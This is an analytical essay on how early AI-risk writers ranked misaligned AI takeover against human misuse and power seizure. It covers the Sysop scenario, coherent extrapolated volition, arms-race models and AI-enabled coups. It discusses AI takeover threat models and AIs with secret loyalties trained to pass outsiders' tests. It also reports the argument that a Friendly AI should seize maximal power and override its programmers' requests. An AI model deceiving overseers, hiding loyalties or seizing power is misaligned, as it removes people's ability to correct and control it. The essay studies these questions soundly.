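The founding authors knew that a government that kept the best AI to itself could threaten everyone else even if the AI obeyed it perfectly. By 2002 Bostrom had listed a worldwide tyranny as an existential risk, and between 2001 and 2004 Yudkowsky wrote about terrorists, corporations and people who want to own the world. But Yudkowsky thought careless programmers were more dangerous than any of them, and Bostrom wrote much less about people abusing AI than about what an AI might do on its own.

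### Why power corrupts people

Yudkowsky thought people abuse power because of how they evolved. *Creating Friendly AI* describes four equally competent candidates for chief of a tribe twenty thousand years ago. The first admits that he wants the perks, so nobody supports him. The second wants to serve the tribe but expects to do only about as well as anyone else, which gives people little reason to choose him. The third also wants to serve, and honestly but wrongly believes he would do far better than the others. The fourth wants the perks and lies about it, but people have evolved to detect lies. The third candidate wins, so over many generations evolution favours people who seek power while sincerely believing that they do it for others.

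An AI has no such ancestors, so Yudkowsky saw no reason for power to corrupt it. He concluded that a Friendly AI should become superintelligent and acquire as much physical power as it could, as fast as it could. He added that this conclusion depended strictly on whether only humans can be corrupted by power.

The argument concerns the AI's character, but people choose its goals, and the third candidate could be one of the programmers. Yudkowsky answered that a Friendly AI is not a tool and would refuse any request from its programmers that it would refuse from a stranger. An AI working for an advertising company might decline to target cigarette advertisements, and one working on nanotechnology might develop defences but not weapons. He thought people could misuse any tool that doesn't understand its purpose, but that a machine that does understand its purpose is no longer a tool. On this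 view, solving Friendliness also solves misuse. That may be true of Friendly AIs, but someone could still build an obedient AI instead.

He gave a similar answer to the worry that the Singularity, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, would be "kind only to the rich". He wrote that this would require a slow Singularity without a Friendly AI, since a Friendly superintelligence with nanotechnology "doesn't care how many green pieces of paper you own". If AI instead improves over decades and companies sell access to it, money matters a great deal.

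### One operating system for the solar system

Yudkowsky's Sysop Scenario ("sysop" is short for "system operator") was partly an answer to human cruelty. He developed it by criticising Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people have become software and live in separate communities called polises, each with its own computers. They are all at peace, but Yudkowsky didn't see why they would be.

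Yudkowsky considered a world in which every new superintelligence founds its own polis and runs it by its own idea of Friendliness. If attacking is easier than defending, the first aggressor conquers everyone else. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. For example, if one superintelligence in a hundred is an aggressor, the chance of meeting none is 37 percent after the first hundred and only 5 percent after three hundred. If defending is easier, a ruling class could create trillions of conscious beings inside its polis and torture them, and nobody outside could get in to stop it.

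He therefore expected the first Friendly superintelligence to become a single operating system for everyone. People could do what they liked with the matter they controlled, but anyone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get the equivalent of an error message. Everyone alive could stay on Earth as a biological human, or become software and receive a six-billionth of the solar system. To stop people from copying themselves into poverty, anyone who created a new citizen might have to give it enough computing power to live on.

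The usual protection against tyranny is to divide power, but Yudkowsky proposed to concentrate it completely. He thought groups of people are more trustworthy than individuals because they correct each other's selfishness and self-deception, and that an AI without these faults would gain nothing from colleagues. This argument overlooks ordinary mistakes, which two AIs from different teams might not share. A second AI could notice an error in the first one's goals and, if it were strong enough, do something about it.

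Yudkowsky considered the Sysop Scenario a prediction about what a Friendly AI would choose, and did not want programmers to build it into one. If nobody could be trusted with so much power, the AI should discover this and leave several independent civilisations. But then the AI has to judge whether it is fit to rule, and people have to hope it judges correctly.

### Accidents before terrorists

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought the Institute had left out politics. In May 2003 he wrote in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, not on researchers' desktops. The owners would choose the AIs' goals, with corporations seeking profit and governments seeking political and military power. He wanted a public movement strong enough to force these organisations to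 protect everyone's interests, and a government agency to monitor them.

In *Re*, a reply posted to two mailing lists the next day, Yudkowsky (2003) wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the danger is that someone will do it by accident. He argued that a corporation that tried to build a superintelligence to maximise its profits would instead get an AI that did something its makers had not intended, and they would die with everyone else. He wrote that people who fought over an AI's values were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

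This reply makes two claims. The first is that people who don't deeply understand AI can't get a superintelligence to do what they want, so their intentions hardly matter. This is an engineering claim, and it may be right. The second, much weaker claim is that people who do understand AI would not abuse it. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone capable of such work would use it for something "so small and mean". But Soviet physicists understood nuclear fission very well, and they built Stalin an atomic bomb. Once someone has worked out how to give an AI goals, an employer who could never have invented the method might still be able to order people to use it.

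Yudkowsky also listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's politics required, and rejected them all. One was that AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' goals. Another was that everybody's AI improves at roughly the same rate, with no hard takeoff and no "first" AI. A third was that government officials can inspect an AI and tell whether it is safe. If AI were like this, he wrote, he might "write it off as ordinary politics". This remark is the most direct evidence that his expectation of a fast takeoff affected how much attention he gave to human motives. In a later message, *RE*, Hibbard (2003) quoted the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who saw the same connection and thought the main division was between people who expected a hard takeoff and people who expected a soft one.

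Yudkowsky and Hibbard also disagreed about whether laws could help. Yudkowsky challenged supporters of regulation to name one enforceable rule that would improve the odds of a good outcome, and said nobody had yet managed it. Hibbard (2003) replied in *Re* that his case rested on how likely unsafe AI was without regulation, not on having all the answers. He later drafted a regulation at the Institute's request. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had already argued that courts couldn't verify whether a programmer had made an AI Friendly, and that a ban would give the advantage to countries and factions that ignored it. Hostile governments appear in Yudkowsky's early work mainly as a reason not to ban AI.

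In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky ranked well-intentioned AI researchers as a more pressing danger than terrorists. People sometimes asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers wrote an AI. He answered that it would cover the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, just as a careless researcher's AI might cover it with tiny smiling faces. He would worry about terrorists when he was "through worrying about brilliant young well-intentioned university AI researchers" with millions in venture capital, because the outcome would be the same and the researchers were far more likely to build an AI first.

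This is a sensible way to rank two causes of the same disaster, but the disaster is the same only if the terrorists fail to control their AI. If they succeed, they get what they wanted, such as a caliphate, and their intentions matter very much to the people living under it.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky considered what to do if somebody could control the AI. He proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which was meant to keep that person from ruling everyone else.

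"Volition" means what people really want, even when they choose mistakenly. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A hasn't really helped him. CEV applies this idea to all of humanity. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would act where those wishes agreed. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about, and where people's wishes were too hard to predict, it would leave the choice open. Yudkowsky intended this only as a starting point, since humanity's extrapolated wishes might be to replace the system or switch it off.

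Two of Yudkowsky's reasons for CEV are about human power. The first was to "avoid hijacking the destiny of humankind". The programmers were "ordinary shmucks", he wrote, and their wishes deserved no more weight than anyone else's. The second was to give people no motive to fight over the AI's goals. He imagined a man called Dennis who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Nobody else would advise the programmers to obey Dennis. If people also can't nominate themselves, they have to recommend a general rule, and the obvious candidate is one that treats everyone alike.

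Yudkowsky tested this by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to control a superintelligence and afraid of ruining the future of Islam through some mistake of their own. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be pointless, because he wouldn't. Their advice has to work for someone whose basic beliefs they consider wrong. They might tell him not to trust his present opinions, to work out what he would think if he knew more, and to include all of humanity in case he is still mistaken. Yudkowsky decided that he should follow this advice himself.

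The argument gives cautious rivals a good reason to agree, but it doesn't deal with Dennis. Yudkowsky explicitly set aside all the projects run by people who just wanted to take over the world, then asked whether the others would have anything to fight about. He didn't say who would stop the excluded projects.

CEV could also end in a tyranny of the majority. Yudkowsky accepted that if 80 percent of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. A reader wanted the AI to protect certain rights whatever the majority wanted. Yudkowsky refused because he thought programmers who wrote in their own bill of rights would be taking over the world, and he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

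Yudkowsky would let the programmers reject an outcome but not shape it. They might appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. If the answer was no, they could try a different method, but he thought they should have only about three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, while choosing among sixteen gives them 4 bits. If someone looks through sixteen futures for one he likes, it is hard to claim that humanity made the choice.

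### Bostrom's tyrants

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom listed eleven ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability. He ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He put a repressive totalitarian world regime in a separate category, "shrieks", for futures in which advanced technology arrives but people get only a small part of what they could have hoped for.

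Bostrom also connected this regime with AI, arguing that a small group that controlled the first superintelligence could choose its goals and use it to set up a world government. If the superintelligence arrived suddenly and was powerful enough to take over, the future might reflect only the peculiar values of its owners or designers. Yudkowsky, by contrast, used the hard takeoff as a reason to worry less about human rivalries.

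In an interview with Andersen (2012), Bostrom said that machine intelligence or nanotechnology might lead to new kinds of weapons, and that existential risks include a permanent global totalitarian dystopia as well as extinction.

*Global Catastrophic Risks* has a chapter on totalitarianism by the economist Bryan Caplan, who asked why totalitarian governments end. Some lose wars, but others soften when a dictator dies and his successors no longer believe in the system. The example of freer and richer countries abroad also weakens them. Technology and politics could remove these weaknesses. A dictator who doesn't age needs no successor, genetic screening might produce more obedient citizens, and under a world government people would have no foreign countries to compare their own with. Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand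 years and then last for at least a thousand. His estimate was 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and 25 percent if only one country was left.

AI plays almost no part in his argument, though it would fit well. An AI that enforced a dead dictator's wishes would solve the succession problem without the need for anti-ageing medicine.

### A single ruler as the cure

Caplan's figures make a world government look like something to avoid. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* gives a more mixed assessment, because a singleton could also solve problems that separate powers can't. Two states that both want to stop an arms race may still continue it because neither can be sure the other has stopped. An agency above them could inspect their laboratories and enforce an agreement to stop.

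Evolution creates a slower version of the same problem. Suppose that two colonies of digital minds start out equal. The first spends everything on copying itself and doubles every year. The second spends most of its time on music and friendship and grows by 1 percent a year. After twenty years the first is about 860,000 times as large, and its way of life has taken over although nobody voted for it. The second colony can't prevent this on its own without giving up what it cares about. LessWrong's entry on singletons lists holding "Darwinian evolutionary pressures in check" as an example of what a singleton could do. It could do this without running everything, and could allow many kinds of society within fixed limits.

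The power that lets a singleton stop every arms race also lets it stop every rebellion, and if it has bad goals, nobody outside it can correct them. Another version of the entry on LessWrong mentions a world government with mind control and mass surveillance as one possible singleton, and says a singleton might destroy civilisation on coming to power. Bostrom treated the number of rulers and the quality of their rule as separate questions, so he could regard a singleton as a possible remedy without trusting any particular candidate.

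### Racing to the precipice

The founding authors' most precise writing about human conflict was on arms races. In their 2010 summary, Yudkowsky and colleagues cited a 2009 paper by Shulman on arms control in a list of useful research projects. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of an arms race.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

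Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by 0.1. When enmity (*e*) is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without being overtaken. At 0.2, the follower does best by choosing 0.1 and letting the leader win. If the leader were more careful, the follower would cut its own precautions just enough to overtake. The chance of disaster is therefore at least 80 percent. With total enmity, the leader can choose at most 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. When *e* is 0.1, the leader can be completely safe, because the follower would rather lose to a careful rival than win by taking risks.

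More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, information also makes it more likely. Suppose again that *e* is 0.5, that each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Cutting precautions then raises a team's chance of winning too little to be worth the danger, so both choose complete safety. When they learn that their capabilities are nearly equal, they know that a small cut in precautions will decide the race.

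The model shows how conflict between people can cause a catastrophe that looks like a technical accident, but its disasters all come from unsafe AI. Only the single number *e* reflects what the winner does to the losers. The model doesn't cover whether the losers are right to fear that treatment, although a high *e* is reasonable if the winner would enslave them.

### How much space each danger received

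In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that an AI that only answered questions, and worked exactly as intended, could still give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, which the operator might not use for the common good. In a chapter on multipolar outcomes, he described a world in which digital workers push human wages below subsistence, so that people without property depend on charity or the state. In the long run, competition might replace conscious minds with more efficient unconscious ones, leaving "a Disneyland without children", a rich economy with nobody to enjoy it.

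Bostrom's remedy was the common good principle, that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. For example, a company could promise in advance to share with everyone any profits above some enormous level, such as a trillion dollars a year. The promise costs little when the company makes it, because it probably won't earn that much. He also thought the gains would be large enough to make almost everybody very rich, so sharing them should be easier than fighting over them. But many rulers have wanted obedience more than money, and the promise binds the company only while somebody can enforce it.

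These passages are short compared with the material around them. Five of the book's fifteen chapters are mainly about why a superintelligence might have harmful goals and how to control or choose them, while the misuse of an obedient AI gets a few paragraphs. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky's chapter on AI is 38 pages long and Caplan's chapter on totalitarianism is 16. The Institute's 2010 summary has a section headed "Indifference, Not Malice", which dismisses malice on the AI's part and doesn't mention human malice.

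The founding authors wrote less about people misusing AI than about AI with bad goals, and the gap in detail is larger than the gap in length. They described how an AI's goals go wrong, how it hides them, how it gets out and what technology it builds. They wrote nothing comparable about a president or a company director. Caplan explained how a tyranny could last but left out AI, and Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in the same book contains almost nothing about tyrants. Nobody in the group combined the two subjects to work out, step by step, how a person might use obedient machines to seize power.

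### Was the Institute's plan a bid for power?

Hanson had compared the Singularity Institute's plan to build the first Friendly AI to a declaration of war. Hibbard objected on democratic grounds, accusing the Institute of contempt for the general public. This reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He thought that movements which claim to act for humanity while despising ordinary people always cause misery when they get power.

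Some of what Yudkowsky wrote supports the charge. If a company's AI unexpectedly began a hard takeoff, he wanted the company to call the Institute's adviser on Friendliness and the adviser to tell nobody else, not even Yudkowsky. He called any other course "an unnecessary risk". A few people would then have made decisions for six billion others. He also acknowledged that CEV would not remove the programmers' influence, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". The programmers had to choose what counts as a person's volition and whose volitions to include.

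His defence was that somebody would build a superintelligence anyway, and that most of the people who might do so had no plan to share control of it, while the Institute at least proposed to give its own staff no special privileges. He also argued that the hard part of refusing to take over the world is refusing when it seems like a good idea, and that CEV was an attempt to commit to refusing in advance. This is a serious answer to the charge of selfishness, because someone who wanted to be a dictator would hardly have spent so much effort on rules against steering the AI.

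Yudkowsky also did not act as if he were racing to build AI first. In the discussion under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky 2008), the AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, warned that a small group that insisted on solving Friendliness first was unlikely to build AI before anyone else. Yudkowsky answered that researchers must put their rivals and the time pressure completely out of their minds, or they won't see what the problem requires. Shulman thought it could sometimes make sense to drop a precaution to beat a more reckless rival, but he also thought people apply this argument in a biased way.

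But everyone else would have had to take the programmers' good intentions on trust, because the Institute offered no way for outsiders to check that the programmers had built CEV, or to remove them if they hadn't. Yudkowsky left the design of the final checks to a theory he had not finished. Even honest programmers could get it wrong. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected in 2012 that any AI set to maximise a "Friendly" goal would be extraordinarily dangerous, as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1* reports. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated goals.

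Hibbard (2005) raised a more practical objection in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*. If the Institute were the first to succeed, he wrote, the American government would take over the project and threaten the staff with prison if they continued or published their work. He knew of a precedent in his own state. When George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, tried to patent an encryption device in 1977, the government stopped him with a similar threat because his work endangered its ability to read other countries' codes. Yudkowsky had written in 2003 that he was not for sale at any price, but that would not prevent a government from seizing the project.

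## How the assumptions affect the ranking of dangers

Hibbard predicted that a government would seize the Institute's project, but a government that did so would gain nothing unless the AI obeyed it, and Yudkowsky doubted that the AI would. The founding texts contain three arguments for ranking misaligned AI above human abuse of AI, though never all in one place. Two of the three depend mostly on something other than a fast takeoff or a single winner, although all three seem to be about those assumptions.

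### No time for misuse

1. To cause a catastrophe through misuse, people need AI that is powerful enough to do enormous harm and still does what they tell it.
2. In a sudden takeoff, AI goes from harmless to uncontrollable within days or weeks, inside one project.
3. So there is almost no period in which many people have AI that is both dangerous and controllable, and misuse is a minor danger.

This argument depends heavily on how sudden the takeoff is. Suppose a sect needs six months to turn an AI's advice into a pathogen and release it. If ten years pass between the first AI that gives useful advice about pathogens and the first that nobody can control, many sects have time to try, but if only three weeks pass, none can finish in time.

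AI may not be harmless before a fast takeoff begins. Bostrom's takeoff starts at roughly human level, but an AI can be dangerous in one field long before that. A program might break into computers better than any person and still be unable to run a shop. People could then misuse AI for a decade before a takeoff that lasts an afternoon. To rule this out, the jump has to begin before AI is dangerous in any field, which is a much stronger claim than that the rise from human level to superintelligence is fast.

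In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the basic danger is the raw power superintelligence gives people, along with the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He thinks many people find a rogue AI implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk, an easy mistake for someone who has only heard about rogue AI.

### Nobody it would obey

1. People can use a superintelligence to rule others only if it obeys them.
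2. When the first one appears, nobody will know how to make it obey.
3. So whoever builds it will lose control of it, and it hardly matters who that is.

Yudkowsky used this argument against Hibbard in 2003, and his institute, MIRI, still uses it. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) contrasts artificial superintelligence (ASI) with ordinary technology, which gives its builder an advantage. With a superintelligence, "the ASI has you". MIRI expects everyone to die whether a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship builds superintelligence. It therefore sees no point in helping the right people to build it first.

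None of these premises is about speed. A person can rule the world with a superintelligent AI that took a weekend to develop if it obeys them, but nobody can rule with one that took thirty years if nobody learned to control it in that time.

### One fair AI for everybody

1. The first superintelligence will be strong enough to stop anyone from oppressing or impoverishing anyone else.
2. If its makers design it well, it will care about everybody.
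3. So whoever solves the design problem also settles who gets what.

This was the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's remark that a Friendly superintelligence wouldn't care how much money people had. But "design it well" combines two achievements, which Bostrom separated in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). One is solving the control problem of getting an AI to do what its designers intend, and the other is solving the political problem of getting the people it empowers to use it for the common good. A team can solve the control problem completely and leave the political problem unchanged or make it more urgent.

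Bayesian Investor's *Book review* of *Superintelligence* had raised a similar point in 2014. The reviewer asked why Bostrom worried more about the operator of a question-answering AI than about the designers of other kinds of AI, who could give their AI goals that favour themselves. For example, a family that owned the winning company could build an AI that looked after the family with perfect reliability.

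Yudkowsky's answer for designers who wanted to be fair was coherent extrapolated volition. If designers don't want to be fair, the premise about caring for everybody is false, and a single winner makes things worse because its victims have no other powerful AI to turn to.

### Dr. Evil and Dr. Amoral

In December 2015, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit that planned to share its AI research freely so that no single company or person would have all the power. The journalist Steven Levy asked them whether this would also help a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most people are good, and that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, much as people do now.

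In *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), Scott Alexander worried less about Dr. Evil than about Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first and doesn't bother with safety. If Dr. Evil managed to use a superintelligence, Alexander wrote, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because any human control over the first superintelligence is more than we have a right to expect. Dr. Amoral's rival, Dr. Good, is willing to spend years on testing, but if he publishes his unfinished work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on.

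Alexander said that the choice between these fears depends on takeoff speed. If AI improves slowly, there will probably be many AIs of similar ability, and people can adjust them until they cooperate. Then it makes sense to worry about who controls them, as OpenAI did. In a hard takeoff, an AI might be as clever as a cow on 1 January and be building a ring around the sun by 1 February. The time between the first useful AI and general confusion would be too short for anyone to control the AIs.

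He also argued separately that a superhuman AI might be hard to control. Google Maps still occasionally directs people over a cliff after years of engineering. Google can patch it, but an AI stronger than its makers might not let them fix its errors. Testing the AI thoroughly while it is only as intelligent as a cow might not help either, because a superhuman AI has many more ways to cause trouble.

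Near the end of the essay, Alexander considered a hard takeoff without the control problem. If AI could quickly become stronger than the American military "while still remaining well-behaved", he wrote, then we would have to worry about Dr. Evil after all. So a hard takeoff removes the worry about Dr. Evil only if the AI is also disobedient.

In a passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued that if there is a hard takeoff and "a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one", publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe AI. Even such a person does harm by building an AI that isn't safe, and Sutskever didn't consider what they would do with one that obeyed them.

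Alexander played down human abuse of AI for two further reasons. The first was that the government would deal with it, since it could break up a company that monopolised AI and would probably act against anyone who became a quarter as powerful as itself. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a company becoming too powerful, if events move slowly enough, but it doesn't help if the head of the government is the one seizing power.

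His other reason was that rule by a company isn't nearly as bad as extinction. He preferred constitutional government to Google secretly building a superintelligence and taking over, but he asked whether the company's co-founder Larry Page would be a worse ruler than the existing ones. Someone prepared to take over the world in secret could be much worse than Page, and Bostrom had already counted permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe.

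*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to the essay, argues that a fast takeoff is unlikely because an AI's knowledge can grow only through contact with the world. It adds that early human-level systems would be hard to hide because they would use so many resources. It accepts that open source might help Dr. Evil or Dr. Amoral, but argues that governments could find their secret projects and stop them if the public demanded it. The essay and the reply recommend opposite policies on openness largely because they expect different takeoffs.

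Bostrom's 2017 paper reached a conclusion closer to Alexander's. He accepted that openness makes it less likely that a small group will capture the future, but it also makes the race closer. Suppose the control system needs six months of work after the rest of the AI is finished. A project with a two-year lead can do that work and stay ahead, while a project with a two-week lead would fall behind. He judged that the closer race mattered more for existential risk. He also thought that making a singleton less likely could itself lead to catastrophe, since a world without one might be unable to stop people from releasing some cheap and devastating weapon.

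Openness is meant to prevent a few people from controlling the future, but if takeoff is sudden, it can also make that outcome more likely. Bostrom considered a case in which enough hardware is already available and one last idea triggers the intelligence explosion. If every project has to make all the discoveries itself, a large laboratory has an overwhelming advantage. If the discoveries are public and only the last idea is missing, a group's chance of finding it might be roughly proportional to its size. With one laboratory of 1,000 researchers and 200 groups of ten, the small groups would have 2,000 of the 3,000 researchers, and the chance that a group of ten wins would be about two-thirds.

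### An example with invented numbers

Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that takeoff is sudden and has a single winner. The winning AI is misaligned with probability 0.8, and in that case it takes over. Otherwise it obeys its owners, and there is a 0.2 probability that they use it to seize power. If takeoff is gradual, many people have powerful AI, and there is a 0.1 probability that somebody misuses it and causes a catastrophe. For now, assume nothing else goes wrong in the gradual case.

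Misaligned takeover then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Human seizure of power has a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036, and misuse 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. These numbers give roughly the founding authors' ranking. Changing the chances of a sudden winner and of misalignment gives the following:

| Sudden single winner | Winning AI is misaligned | Misaligned takeover | Human seizure of power | Catastrophic misuse |
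|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.036 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.144 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.080 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.09 |

The likelihood of misuse depends entirely on the chance of a sudden winner. When that chance falls from 0.9 to 0.1, misuse becomes nine times as likely, and in the last two rows of the table it is the most likely catastrophe. The assumption of a sudden winner can therefore explain why the founding authors neglected misuse.

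It works much less well for power concentration. The chance of a sudden winner multiplies both dangers equally, so it can't affect which of them is larger. If *m* is the probability of misalignment and *h* is the probability that owners of an obedient AI seize power, misaligned takeover is *m* / ((1 − *m*)*h*) times as likely as human seizure. With *h* at 0.2, this ratio is 20 when *m* is 0.8 and 1.25 when *m* is 0.2, in all three rows. The two dangers are equally likely when *m* is one sixth.

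Humans can also seize power in a gradual takeoff. If they have a 0.05 probability of doing so in that case, and the probability that the winning AI is misaligned stays at 0.8, then raising the chance of a sudden winner from 0.1 to 0.9 slightly lowers the total probability of human seizure of power, from 0.049 to 0.041. If the probability of misalignment is 0.2, the same change raises the total from 0.061 to 0.149. With these numbers, a sudden takeoff makes human seizure of power less likely only if the winning AI has more than a 75 percent chance of being misaligned.

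The risk of power concentration is highest when there is a single winner whose AI is certain to obey. If misalignment falls to zero and a sudden winner has a probability of 0.9, human seizure has a probability of 0.18, excluding the gradual case. Better alignment is still well worth having. When misalignment falls from 0.8 to 0.2 in the first two rows of the table, misaligned takeover becomes 0.54 less likely and human seizure becomes 0.108 more likely. The increase in human seizure offsets a fifth of the gain because a fifth of the owners abuse their obedient AI.

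The table treats suddenness and misalignment as independent, which they probably aren't. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI, said that if progress is gradual, people will probably see small failures before disastrous ones, and institutions will have more time to prepare. A sudden takeoff removes these opportunities and so makes misalignment more likely. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff can therefore reasonably worry less about dictators, but only because they expect the dictators' AI to disobey.

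Probabilities also leave out how bad each outcome is. Suppose misalignment has a probability of 0.2, which makes misaligned takeover and human seizure almost equally likely in a sudden takeoff. Someone who shares Alexander's view of Page might consider rule by a company a hundredth as bad as extinction, and would then rank misalignment as the far greater danger. Someone who expects the ruler to be a sadist who never dies might put human seizure first. Bayesian Investor took a middle position on a related case, a superintelligence derived from a human mind. Judging by the people who have taken over large countries, the reviewer didn't expect such a mind to be safe or friendly if it conquered the world, but thought it would be better than an AI that filled the world with smiling faces.

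### If alignment is as hard as MIRI thinks

The best defence of the founding texts' ranking is that *m* is close to 1. If *m* is 0.95 and *h* is still 0.2, misaligned takeover is 95 times as likely as human seizure of power. Even if every owner of an obedient AI seized power, misaligned takeover would be 19 times as likely.

In arguing for such a high number, MIRI distinguishes two difficulties. Outer alignment is choosing a goal that would be safe for a superintelligence to pursue, and inner alignment is getting any chosen goal into the AI. If outer alignment were the only obstacle, a dictator with simple wishes might succeed where a humanitarian trying to describe everything humanity values failed. But MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem and says developers are extremely far from being able to "make wishes" with a superintelligence. If so, a dictator would be no more able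 than anyone else to give one a goal.

MIRI compares training an AI with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, but people evolved desires such as a taste for sugar and fat rather than a wish to have as many descendants as possible. That taste served them well until junk food was invented. Training may likewise give an AI goals that lead to good behaviour in the laboratory but very different behaviour once the AI has more power. Tests may not reveal this, just as giving someone power in a board game while he knows you are watching won't show whether he would abuse real power. A real test would have to give the AI a chance to take over, and people wouldn't get a second try if the AI failed it. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene forcefully.

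These comparisons are good reasons to distrust an AI that merely behaves well, but they don't establish a number like 0.95. Unlike evolution, engineers can inspect the system they are shaping and design experiments to find out what it wants, even if they do both badly. A review on the legal-affairs site Lawfare of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists the difficulty of alignment among three questions the book doesn't conclusively settle. If alignment is moderately hard, with perhaps an even chance of success, then misaligned takeover is only five times as likely as human seizure in the example, and nobody could justify leaving out the smaller danger.

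### Obedience that lasts long enough

The best objection to the ranking is that even if nobody can control a superintelligence, a would-be dictator may not need one, because his AI has to obey him only until nobody can remove him. MIRI accepts that developers can usually get today's AI systems working by trial and error. Its argument that they get only one try applies to AI that could take over by itself.

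Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups at Forethought, told Filan (2025), in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that he strongly expects secret loyalties to become feasible before scheming. An AI with a secret loyalty pretends to serve everybody while it works for one person or group. An AI that schemes on its own initiative has to work out its situation and how to deceive people by itself, whereas a company could put a million very capable AIs to work training a secretly loyal AI to pass every test that outsiders might use. If Davidson is right, some AI will be loyal enough to use in a coup before any AI is capable of betraying the plotters.

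Filan suggested that fear of misalignment might deter the plotters. A company head who can make an AI hide its loyalties should wonder whether it is also hiding some from him. Even a 5 percent chance of handing the world to a rogue AI seems like a bad bet for someone who already lives comfortably. Davidson replied that the company would have accepted much of that risk when it decided to release the AI, and that training it to be loyal to someone wouldn't obviously make it more likely to rebel. He agreed that plotters would probably have to get their AI into the armed forces faster than they otherwise would, and that worry about misalignment might make them hesitate.

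This deterrent depends on what the plotters believe about alignment. If alignment is very hard but looks easy to them, they will go ahead with the coup, and people will experience it whether or not the AI later turns on its owner.

A coup might not require an AI that is better than people at everything. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos* argues that a small group might not need overwhelming force if it could cause targeted disruption at the right moment. Its example is Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic made available to selected partners, such as Apple and JP Morgan Chase, for defensive work. Someone with similar access and worse intentions could try to disable a rival's communications during a constitutional crisis.

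In the invented example, suppose there is also a 0.1 probability that somebody seizes power with weaker AI before the takeoff begins. This probability doesn't depend on *m*, so it stays at 0.1 even if every superintelligence is certain to be misaligned. In the first row of the table, the probability of human seizure rises from 0.036 to about 0.13. Misaligned takeover is still the larger danger there, but by a much smaller margin.

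A defender of the original ranking could reply that the new dictator will later build a superintelligence and lose control of it, so the world ends the same way. If so, stopping the coup would have been one way to stop the AI. But the dictator might also decide not to build it, because he would have less reason to hurry without rivals and the AI could overthrow him.

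## Whether the risk argument needs a sudden jump

Between 2018 and 2021 several researchers, many of them at FHI, asked how much of the original argument still holds without a sudden jump in ability. If AI improves gradually, developers have some time to test each version before building the next, so misaligned AI may be less dangerous than the founding authors thought.

Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, which he wrote while at FHI, argued that *Superintelligence* relies on a discontinuity for three of its steps:

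- One AI system gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- People can't solve the alignment problem by trial and error.
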